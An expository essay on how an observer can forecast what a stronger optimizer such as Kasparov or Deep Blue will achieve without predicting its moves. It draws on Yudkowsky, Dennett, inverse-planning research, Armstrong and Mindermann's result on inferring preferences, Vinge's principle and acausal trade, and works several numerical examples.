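# Predicting what a stronger optimizer will achieve without predicting its actions

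## Knowing the result without knowing the moves

An outcome forecast is a probability for a class of end results, such as "White wins" or "the car reaches the airport". An action forecast is a probability for the particular things an agent will do along the way, such as the next chess move or the next left turn. Someone watching a far more skilled agent can often forecast the outcome well while being almost unable to forecast the actions. Philosophers and decision theorists have tried to explain why this works. Some of them also think that two agents who can never communicate might cooperate based on such forecasts about each other.

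The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is no contender for the title. Yudkowsky is a much weaker player than either. To guess either player's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore does not change which moves he expects to see, which raises the question of what that belief consists of.

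His answer is that the belief concerns the end of the game. An observer can sort all final positions into wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G, counting a resignation as a loss. For illustration, the observer might give a Kasparov win 60 percent, a draw 30 percent, and a win for Mr. G 10 percent. The more the observer rates Kasparov above Mr. G, the more probability goes to a Kasparov win. Each class covers an enormous number of positions, so the forecast is very vague about the final position, but it can still be wrong. Yudkowsky calls it falsifiable, which is a little strong for a single game, since a player with a 10 percent chance sometimes wins. Over twenty games, these figures imply about 15 points for Kasparov, and an even score would count heavily against them.

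Yudkowsky's second example is being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The traveller can't predict whether the car will go left, right or straight at each intersection, but accepts the ride, with a flight leaving soon, because they expect to reach the airport. They would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and had to take a completely different route.

An ordinary method for predicting where something will end up also predicts where it will be along the way. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be in a century steps a model forward from their current positions, which also gives the positions in between. Sometimes a shortcut makes the steps unnecessary. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even. But the same rule also gives the face at minute 37, which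 is tails. The traveller's model predicts only the last stop, and it doesn't need the starting point.

What the traveller does need is some knowledge of the friend:

- The friend wants the traveller to catch the flight.
- The friend plans and drives well enough to get there, if that is the aim.
- The friend knows this city well enough for the skill to work here.

To predict the result, the observer must know the agent's goal, its competence (how reliably it reaches its target across the situations it may meet), and that the competence fits the present setting. The observer does not need to know the starting point, the map or the route. The third requirement is easy to overlook. Kasparov's chess record, for example, does not help an observer predict where a car will end up if he is driving it. Yudkowsky describes this fit as a very abstract relation between the friend and the city, because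 the traveller can rely on it without knowing a single street.

Yudkowsky calls whatever supports forecasts of this kind an "optimization process", and he counts natural selection as one. An optimization process, or optimizer, is anything that steers events toward a target and adjusts its actions to circumstances in order to reach it. One reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, objected that a pinball would do just as well as an example, since nobody can easily compute its path off the bumpers but everybody knows it will end in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader answered that the ball's arrival depends on the layout of the machine. If the hole is blocked, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas the friend adjusts to a closed road by taking another one.

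Another commenter offered the thermostat as a parallel. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict that the room will stay near 20°C, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat counts as an optimizer, as the friend does, so an optimizer need not be very intelligent. According to the commenter, the result is predictable because the system selects its actions to produce it.

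### The prisoner's dilemma

Kasparov plays the same game whether or not a spectator has formed a view of it. Things get harder when the agent under observation is observing back, and each has to choose in the light of what the other will do. Game theorists' simplest model of that predicament is the prisoner's dilemma, whose discovery they usually credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither learns the other's choice beforehand. With commonly used payoffs, the game looks like this:

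| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns A 2 more in the first case and 1 more in the second, so A defects. B faces the same payoffs and defects too. Each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. A does not have to predict B's choice, because the argument requires only that the players know their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes.

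A and B play the game once and never meet again, so they can't use the familiar remedy of rewarding and punishing each other in later rounds. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the two did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round.

The dilemma also describes exchange. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to keep their cap or hand it over. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Having both caps is then worth 4, and each does best by receiving a cap without giving one. The table uses 5 instead of 4, which means that the cap a person keeps is worth more to them if they also receive the other. Cheating a cooperator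 then gains 2 instead of 1. Honest exchange, worth 3 to each, still beats taking turns at cheating, which would average 2.5.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. Each agent acts on its reasoning about the other. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Acausal Trade* adds that the agents may not even have direct evidence of each other's existence.

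Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has proved theorems related to the idea, gives a simple case in *acausal normalcy* (2023). Civilization A cares about animals living happy lives, civilization B cares about beautiful paperclips, and no signal can pass between them. A could make some paperclips, and B could make sure that some animals live well. The paperclips would stay with A, which has no use for them, and the animals would stay with B. If each side gives up something worth 1 to itself to create something worth 3 to the other, this is the same as the exchange of caps, except that neither side will ever see what it got.

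Two agents can gain from this kind of trade when each has resources that are more useful for the other's goal. In the wiki entry's toy example, one agent's goal takes mostly time to fulfil and the other's takes mostly space, so an agent with plenty of the wrong resource can do little for its own goal and a lot for the other's. The agent must also care about things it will never observe. The entry answers the doubt that any agent does by pointing out that people already care about suffering in distant countries and among the long dead. That seems right, but it shows only that such preferences are possible, and an agent without them has nothing to gain from the trade.

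Trust is the harder part, because A has no contract with B, no reputation to protect and no means of retaliation. Prediction is supposed to hold the arrangement together. Each side is a conditional cooperator, meaning it cooperates if, and only if, it concludes that the other does. B bases its choice on a judgement about A, much as the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts on a forecast of the player's choice. A could try to cheat by letting B commit itself and then backing out, but this fails if B predicts well enough to have foreseen it. This weakens the argument for defection, which held B's choice fixed while A compared 3 with 5 and 0 with 1. If B cooperates only when A does, the comparison that matters to A is between 3 and 1.

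In the special case where B is an exact copy of A, A can predict B's choice by introspection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses this case as the twin prisoner's dilemma. Classical game theory still recommends defection, but an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will expect the two to match, and will cooperate. The wiki entry on acausal trade does not require the agents to be identical or even similar. If one agent values paperclips and the other values animals, they cannot count on thinking alike, so A has to find out about B in some other way.

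### The regress of mutual simulation

If A had B's program, or a good enough model of B, it could run it to see what B would choose. This can fail when B does the same to A. Suppose each agent simulates the other, cooperates if the simulated agent cooperates, and otherwise defects. A simulates B, but the simulated B must simulate A to decide, and that simulated A must simulate B again, without end. No simulation ever returns an answer, so neither agent ever chooses, however much computing power it has.

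Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the same problem for players who know each other's programs. Running the opponent's program is sensible as long as that program halts, but the plan fails when every player adopts it. Their example is Vizzini in *The Princess Bride*, who tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley.

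One tempting way to stop is to assume that the other side is simpler than oneself, but if both sides do this, each is wrong about the other. Meulemans and colleagues find this assumption in recent work on learning programs, where a program often accounts for its influence on what the others learn but assumes that the others don't do the same.

A better repair is a program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 for ε = 0.05. The last level cooperates and each level above copies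 the one below, so the top level cooperates too. However, with ε = 0.05 the program also cooperates 5 percent of the time with an agent that always defects. With three or more players, a program that simulates two others may start nearly two new simulations for each one it runs, and the process can grow without end.

Wyeth and colleagues take a more abstract approach. They give all players access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. This could create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle for which of two outputs it is less likely to produce, and then produce that one. The oracle avoids the paradox by choosing between the two answers with equal probability, which makes the outputs equally likely, so neither answer is false. With the oracle,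 players can hold consistent beliefs about each other's strategies. No real computer can implement the oracle. A computer can approximate its answers ever more closely, but there is no general way to tell how close the approximation is.

Even a simulation that is guaranteed to stop requires a copy of B's program. Civilization A has no copy if it has never had contact with B, and if B is much more sophisticated, A could not run the program anyway. Critch proposes that the two sides reason about each other, by argument or formal proof, instead of simulating each other.

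Forecasting only the outcome looks like an easier way to avoid a simulation that never ends. The traveller in the car doesn't simulate the driver. Likewise, A might conclude that B will cooperate by knowing what B wants and that B is good at getting it, without following B's reasoning step by step. *Acausal Trade* makes this claim. The entry lists source code, similarity and simulation as ways to predict the other agent, then adds that much less is enough. A needs only probable knowledge that B is a powerful optimizer, that B can turn resources to its own ends, and that B has a particular utility function (a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome). The supporting argument relies on symmetry. If one agent could do best by defecting, so could the other. Both would then defect and get less than they could have had, so the best program for either is one that cooperates.

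The parallel with chess is loose. When an observer forecasts that Kasparov will win, winning is what Kasparov is trying to do. B is trying to get a high payoff, and cooperating is only a move it might make to get one. B gets the highest payoff in the table, 5, by defecting while A cooperates. An observer could therefore be quite certain of B's goal and skill and still not know which move to expect. It remains open when anyone is justified in forecasting the result of an optimizer's actions without forecasting the actions, and whether A can use such a forecast about B to decide whether to cooperate.

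## How a goal and a level of skill yield a forecast

By 1971 the best chess computers were so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves by following the program. An opponent could still make useful guesses about those moves. To explain how, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three stances that a person can take toward such a machine.

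In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the machine's material state and the laws of nature. Someone could in principle trace the effects of a typed move through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. In practice people reserve this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. In the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes that each part does its job. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The opponent works out the best move, given the goals of chess and what the machine knows about the position, and expects the machine to play it. Dennett adds that the prediction is the same whether or not the machine really has beliefs.

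In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the procedure in general terms. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, the observer predicts that it will go for the cheese.

This is an action forecast, and the observer has to find the rational action before predicting it. As Dennett recognized in 1971, the method may therefore fail when the observer is worse than the computer at finding good moves. It may also fail when no single move is best, or when the observer misjudges what the computer knows. Even when it works, it mostly rules moves out. In 1981 he guessed that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he wrote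 that the stance can usually eliminate ninety percent of the legal moves. With 35 legal moves, a common number in the middle of a game, that leaves three or four.

### Forecasting only the result

The stance also has a weaker use, which does not require the observer to find the rational action. Dennett would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. To make that bet, he has to do the multiplication himself. If he gave them paper and asked for the product of two eight-digit numbers, he could not say which digits they would write without doing the work. He could still expect most of them to write the correct product, because they want to get it right and know how to multiply. "The correct product" describes the result by how well it serves the goal, so he can use the description without knowing the number.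 Similarly, a spectator who cannot find White's moves can still predict that White will win.

In *True Believers*, Dennett illustrates such a forecast with a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who predicts people by physics alone, without treating them as agents. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested that beings of vastly superior intelligence might be able to do this. Both contestants watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. Her replies make clear that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling doesn't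 need to know about the intersection, because the driver will deal with whatever is there. Yudkowsky's ride to the airport, published twenty-seven years later, is essentially the same example.

Dennett thinks that the Martian, though accurate, misses something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martian can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. An outcome forecast relies on the fact that many different sequences of movements lead to the same outcome, and calculating the one actual sequence does not reveal this.

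The stance can be worth using even for an observer who knows the physics perfectly. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The rule fixes every future state exactly, and a large enough pattern of cells could run a chess program. An observer could predict the program's next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or could think about chess and guess. The guess might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break it. Dennett treats this as trading accuracy for ease, and people would accept quite a few errors to avoid that much calculation.

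### Inferring the goal

Mrs. Gardner's caller had announced his plans, but more often the observer has to guess the goal and correct the guess by watching. For people, Dennett starts from basic desires such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer then works out the details from the person's behaviour, which even infants seem able to do.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then took the block away and showed two endings, one in which the small circle made the same jump over empty space and one in which it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, which psychologists treat as a sign of surprise, although they had seen the jump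 many times and had never seen the straight path. A control group had first watched the same jump with the block out of the way, so that the jump served no purpose. These infants did not look longer at the jump.

The infants in the main group apparently treated reaching the large circle as the goal and expected the small circle to get there efficiently. That gave them an expectation about a movement they had never seen. Looking times are indirect evidence, though, and do not show that infants think circles have desires.

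Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, gave this kind of inference a mathematical form. A planner starts with a goal and produces a path. Their model works backwards from the path to the goal by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

In the model, the agent usually takes an efficient step toward its goal. Suppose a walker is equally likely to be heading for a bakery or a bank. At the next corner, people going to the bakery turn left 90 percent of the time, and people going to the bank turn left 20 percent of the time. If the walker turns left, the probability that the bakery is the destination rises from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. Another left turn at a corner with the same percentages raises it to about 95 percent.

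To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed adults an animated figure moving past obstacles in a space with three marked goals. They stopped the animation at various points and asked how likely each goal was. The model's probabilities came close to people's ratings, especially when the model allowed for the figure changing its goal along the way.

### Measuring competence in bits

A goal ranks the possible results from best to worst. To forecast how high the actual result will come, the observer also needs an estimate of skill. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure it. Count the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one it reached. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

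bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches, and an agent ranks all 1,024 settings without ties. If the agent reaches its favourite, only 1 setting in 1,024 is at least as good, so it scores −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. The sixteenth-best setting scores 6 bits, the 512th scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Each additional bit halves the share of settings at least as good as the one reached. If some settings are likelier than others without an optimizer, the observer computes this share by adding up the settings' probabilities instead of counting them.

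An estimate of skill in this form translates into a forecast. An observer who is 95 percent sure that the agent will achieve at least 6 bits should give a total probability of 95 percent to the agent's sixteen favourite settings. The observer needs to know how the agent ranks the settings, but not which switches it will flip first or how it will work out what to do.

But a single score is weak evidence of competence. Someone who flips the switches at random will hit the agent's favourite setting about once in 1,024 tries, and will then score 10 bits. One commenter on the essay suggested averaging the score over the results an optimizer is expected to produce, which comes closer to measuring how reliably it succeeds.

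Another commenter pointed out that a high score isn't always evidence that an optimizer is present. Suppose any optimizer in a certain setting would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 times. To use the score as evidence, an observer must also have some idea of how well an optimizer would have done.

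The score also doesn't measure difficulty. A third reader compared two tasks for a program that outputs ten million bits. The first is to make all the bits the same, which has only two solutions, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to encode a pleasant song, which has vastly more solutions, so success scores less, though most people would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short solution at once, and that a mind searching blindly would struggle with it. High scores on one kind of task therefore don't guarantee high scores on another, so the observer has to ask whether the agent's skill fits the setting.

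The score also doesn't measure intelligence. In one reader's example, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account gains more optimization power than Einstein. That may be a defect in a definition of intelligence, but it is useful for forecasting, because the password helps predict which of the two will own a yacht next year.

### Disturbances, pinballs and thermostats

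*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Another example is a house under construction, together with its builders. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders put them back in the morning. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. Neither is a set of rolling billiard balls, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

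Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the final state is, whereas Flint looks at whether the process would recover if disturbed, which explains more about when an outcome forecast will hold. The traveller can ignore where the friend lives because the car would reach the airport from any address in the city. It would also get there if a road were closed, but it may not if an axle broke. Flint points out that adding a robot to a system can make it sturdier in some ways and more fragile in others. A robot can overcome many obstacles in the world, yet a tiny change to its memory can disable it or even reverse its goal. An observer who has only seen it deal with obstacles has little basis for predicting how it will behave when damaged.

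The definition also helps with the objection that a pinball, too, ends in a predictable place. Flint counts a ball rolling in a valley as a weak optimizing system. The ball reaches the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way, but a barrier can stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint treats the difference between the ball alone and the ball with the robot as one of degree.

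Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* tried to distinguish more sharply between a chess player and a physical system whose end state is predictable. One remarked that water never climbs a small rise to reach a longer drop beyond it, whereas a chess player may give up a queen to win the game. Another argued that an observer who knows the chances at every bounce can work out that a pinball will reach the bottom without considering its destination, but must know that Kasparov is trying to win in order to predict that he will.

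Other outcomes are predictable without any steering. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, heads has about a 99.9 percent chance of coming up between 450 and 550 times. But nearly all possible sequences of tosses fall in that range, so a result within it may score as little as about 0.002 bits. The pinball's score depends on the baseline. Compared with a ball placed at random on the table, one that ends in the hole scores several bits. If the baseline already includes gravity and the slope of the table, the ball is almost certain to end in the hole, so its score is close to zero.

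Dennett and Yudkowsky both add that talk of goals has to improve the prediction. Dennett could describe a lectern as a rational agent whose greatest desire is to stay where it is, and the description would fit perfectly, but everyone already knew that the lectern would stay there. Yudkowsky similarly says that nothing is gained by adding that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads. He thinks talk of goals is worthwhile when disturbances make the individual steps unpredictable but a narrow result is still predictable.

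A thermostat meets that condition. Richard, the commenter who raised it, argued that Yudkowsky's examples are not strange, since all control systems behave this way. Another commenter, Patrick, answered that this was Yudkowsky's point, and that Yudkowsky was contrasting such systems with the great majority of physical systems, in which nothing is steering. Richard replied that even astronomers can predict a planet's future position without calculating the positions in between. They fit an orbit to their observations and correct it for the pull of other bodies.

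The forecast of the room's temperature is still sound, for the same reason as the forecast about the car. The thermostat copes with fewer disturbances, and it may fail to keep the room warm if a window breaks on a cold night. Dennett likewise thinks a person differs from a thermostat only in degree, by having enormously more ways to learn about the world and respond to it.

### Behaviour does not fix the goal

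Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent was fairly competent in order to infer its goals, while Yudkowsky assumes a goal in order to measure competence. Dennett noticed this circularity in 1971. Standing under a tree may show that a man believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no amount of observed behaviour is enough, on its own, to determine both an agent's goals and its competence.

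"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent by a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

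Applied to Kasparov, their argument yields several descriptions that fit his games equally well:

- He wants to win and is brilliant at choosing moves.
- He wants to lose and is so bad at it that he always chooses the moves a brilliant player would choose to win.
- He wants nothing and plays each move out of fixed habit.
- He values each move for its own sake and never looks beyond it.

The essay *Defining optimization* mentions a similar problem. Whatever a system does, someone can say that it was optimizing for exactly that.

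Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a description. Any combination of planner and reward function contains enough information to produce the policy. The description of Kasparov as a creature of habit contains little more than that, so it is among the simplest. The description of him as a player who tries to lose and fails is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the goal and the planner's response to it. This argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favours the sensible description.

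This result limits forecasting less than it seems to, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the complete policy and can therefore already predict every action. A Kasparov who wants to win and is brilliant at it makes the same moves, and wins the same games, as a Kasparov who wants to lose and fails. The two descriptions give different forecasts only if something changes. If he became better at pursuing his goal, the Kasparov who wants to win would win even more often, while the one who wants to lose would start losing. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to do him a favour. In Critch's example of trade without contact, civilization A makes paperclips for civilization B. If A has B's preference backwards, it is making something B would give up resources to avoid.

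Real observers see only part of a policy and use the presumed goal to fill in the rest, so their forecasts can differ. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a third, Ella. Both predict her well over the long run, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett holds that even her suicide need not show that Brown's interpretation was better overall, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong.

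Ten years earlier he had thought that radically different interpretations of the same person were hardly a practical concern. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated decodings. But this holds only if the codebreaker can assume the key is much shorter than the message. If the key may be as long as the message, any text of the right length is a possible decoding, however much of the message the codebreaker collects. A planner that may turn any reward function into any policy is like such a key, so the policy alone can't reveal the reward function.

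To infer a goal, the observer has to limit which planners or reward functions, or both, are considered possible. Armstrong and Mindermann call such limits normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. A common one is noisy rationality, which says that the agent may choose any action but is more likely to choose one that serves its goal better. Baker and colleagues make a similar assumption. It rules out agents that achieve their goals less well than they would by acting at random. It also misreads people who make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, if someone always leaves too late for the train, the observer will infer that they want to miss it. Other researchers therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the preferences. This works only to the extent that they model the right biases.

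In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett assumes that natural selection makes creatures respond appropriately to their surroundings. He suggests that an observer on a distant planet could work out what helps and harms the inhabitants, and attribute desires to them on that basis. This is a starting point for inferring desires about food and danger, but it would hardly lead anyone to expect a life devoted to chess. Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are not roughly the same as evolution's. They also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that humans must share some normative assumptions. A spectator watching Kasparov play applies these assumptions without noticing, but a civilization trying to work out what a very different one wants could not take for granted that the other shares them.

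## Why beliefs about the moves do not add up to the belief about the result

A weaker player who knows that Kasparov is trying to win still cannot predict all of his moves. Anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov, because in each position they could make the move they predicted for him.

This observation is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, although his own version was about stories. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an article in an online encyclopedia, quotes his account of an early attempt to write about superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky later made it a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because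 an author who really knew how such a character would think would be that smart too. Authors can cheat a little, for instance by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the chess version, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided in order to build a program that played better than they did. The principle applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned the best replies already plays as well as possible, so no opponent's moves can be too clever for them to understand.

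As one reader objected, a person with an absurd amount of time could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. But they could also use the same calculations to choose their own moves, and would then play as well as Deep Blue. The claim that an observer can't predict the moves is therefore about what the observer can work out in the time available.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that it is smarter. This rules out only exact and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can still do better than chance. For example, Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, can predict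 that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn than his king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it.

Predicting Kasparov's moves exactly would take more than equal skill. He sometimes makes mistakes, and an observer who always found the best move would fail to predict them. Unpredictability does not show skill either, since someone who picks legal moves at random is very easy to beat despite being very hard to predict.

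As an observer facing a stronger player comes to think the player is more skilled, they become less sure of the exact moves and more sure of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state as peculiar. A thought experiment shows that the observer's belief about the result isn't built from beliefs about the moves, even though the moves produce the result.

### A player made from the forecast

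The observer may be unable to name the champion's next move and still have a calibrated forecast of it. A forecast is calibrated if moves given a 10 percent chance are played about one time in ten, and likewise for every other probability. If there are 20 legal moves, the observer can achieve this simply by giving each one 5 percent, because exactly one of the 20 will be played, but that forecast is nearly useless. A better forecaster stays calibrated while giving more probability to the moves that the champion actually plays.

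In each position, a machine could draw its move at random, giving each move the probability that the observer assigns to Deep Blue playing it. Arbital calls this machine RandomBlue. Yudkowsky had described the same kind of machine in 2008, with himself forecasting Kasparov's moves.

In any given position, the observer has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. If they think Deep Blue has a 2 percent chance of sacrificing its queen, they think the same of RandomBlue. Yet they expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Yudkowsky expected to beat the random Kasparov easily, because he would always play the best move he could see, whereas the machine would do so only some of the time.

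Yudkowsky explained the machine's weakness by saying that it would sometimes make dreadful moves the real Kasparov would never make. A reader pointed out that this can't be quite right. If Yudkowsky were certain that Kasparov would never make a move, he would give it a probability of zero, and the machine would never make it either. The machine goes wrong mainly by making moves at the wrong time. Suppose the observer gives a queen sacrifice a 2 percent chance in each of 100 positions. Kasparov sacrifices his queen in the two positions where it wins. The machine also does it about twice, but in positions picked by chance, where it usually just loses a queen. One such mistake can decide a game, and a 2 percent risk on each of 40 moves gives a 55 percent chance of at least one.

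### The same moves with different results

We can calculate the difference in a smaller example. Suppose a player has two moves. Move X wins with probability 0.6. Move Y wins with probability 0.9 in one case in ten and 0.1 in the others. The champion, but not the observer, can tell which case holds.

The champion plays Y when it is the better move, which is a tenth of the time, and otherwise plays X. The observer knows this, so their forecast is 90 percent for X and 10 percent for Y. The random copy follows the forecast, and it also plays Y a tenth of the time. But since its lottery has nothing to do with the position, only one in ten of its Y moves comes in a good case. On average, its Y moves win with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The overall chances of winning are:

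- Champion: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63
- Random copy: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.558

| The observer's estimate | Champion | Random copy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of playing Y | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of winning, before the move | 63% | 55.8% |
| Probability of winning, after seeing X | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of winning, after seeing Y | 90% | 18% |

If the observer took over the position, they would always play X and win 60 percent of the time. The champion wins more often than that, and the copy wins less often, even though the copy is made entirely from the observer's knowledge.

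The forecasts differ most after an unexpected move. When the champion plays Y, the observer learns that this must be one of the good cases and raises the estimate from 63 to 90 percent. The same move by the copy shows only how the lottery came out, so the estimate falls from 55.8 to 18 percent. Yudkowsky says he would groan at a surprising move by a superior opponent and rub his hands at the same move by the random one.

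The observer can also use the champion's choice to learn about the move not played. If the champion plays X, this cannot be a case where Y works well, so the observer's estimate of what Y would have achieved falls from 18 to 10 percent. If the copy plays X, that estimate stays at 18 percent.

What the action forecast leaves out is how well the player's choices match the facts that the observer lacks. Let q be the share of a player's Y moves that come in good cases. For any player who plays Y a tenth of the time:

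P(win) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)) = 0.55 + 0.08q

The champion has a q of 1, the copy has a q of 0.1, and a fallible expert would be somewhere in between. An expert with a q of 0.625 wins 60 percent of the time, no more often than an observer who always plays X. The observer can be perfectly calibrated about how often the player chooses Y without knowing anything about q. To forecast the result, the observer needs a separate belief about the player's competence.

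A surprising move can be bad news for the champion. Arbital notes that Deep Blue may pass over the expected move because that move is worse than it looked. Suppose Y always wins 18 percent of the time, and X wins 60 percent of the time except in one case in ten, when a hidden flaw reduces its chance of winning to 5 percent. The champion again plays Y a tenth of the time and wins about 56 percent overall. But an observer who sees Y should now lower the estimate to 18 percent. Arbital argues that a very unexpected move is usually an unexpectedly good one, because it had to beat every alternative and not just the one the observer favoured. That seems reasonable for most positions, but less so when the champion has few alternatives.

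### Choices as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses an even simpler version of the problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and opens it. An observer who doesn't know gives the expert a 50 percent chance of opening each box. Once the expert has opened box 1, the observer can be certain, before seeing inside, that it holds the prize.

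Suppose a machine then imitates the expert by choosing a box at random, with the probabilities in the observer's forecast. It picks each box half the time, as the expert does, and finds the prize half the time. But if the machine updates its beliefs as though the expert had made the choice, it becomes certain that it has picked the right box, whichever one it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In our example, an observer would make the same mistake by raising the estimate to 90 percent after seeing the random copy play Y.

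Distinguishing two probabilities avoids the mistake. P(prize | box 1) is the chance of a prize given that the expert chose box 1, and it equals 1. P(prize | do(box 1)) is the chance of a prize if something unconnected with the prize's location selects box 1, and it equals ½. The two differ because the prize's location influences the expert's choice and also determines what is in the box. If the observer can see where the prize is, the two become equal, because the expert's choice adds no information about the location.

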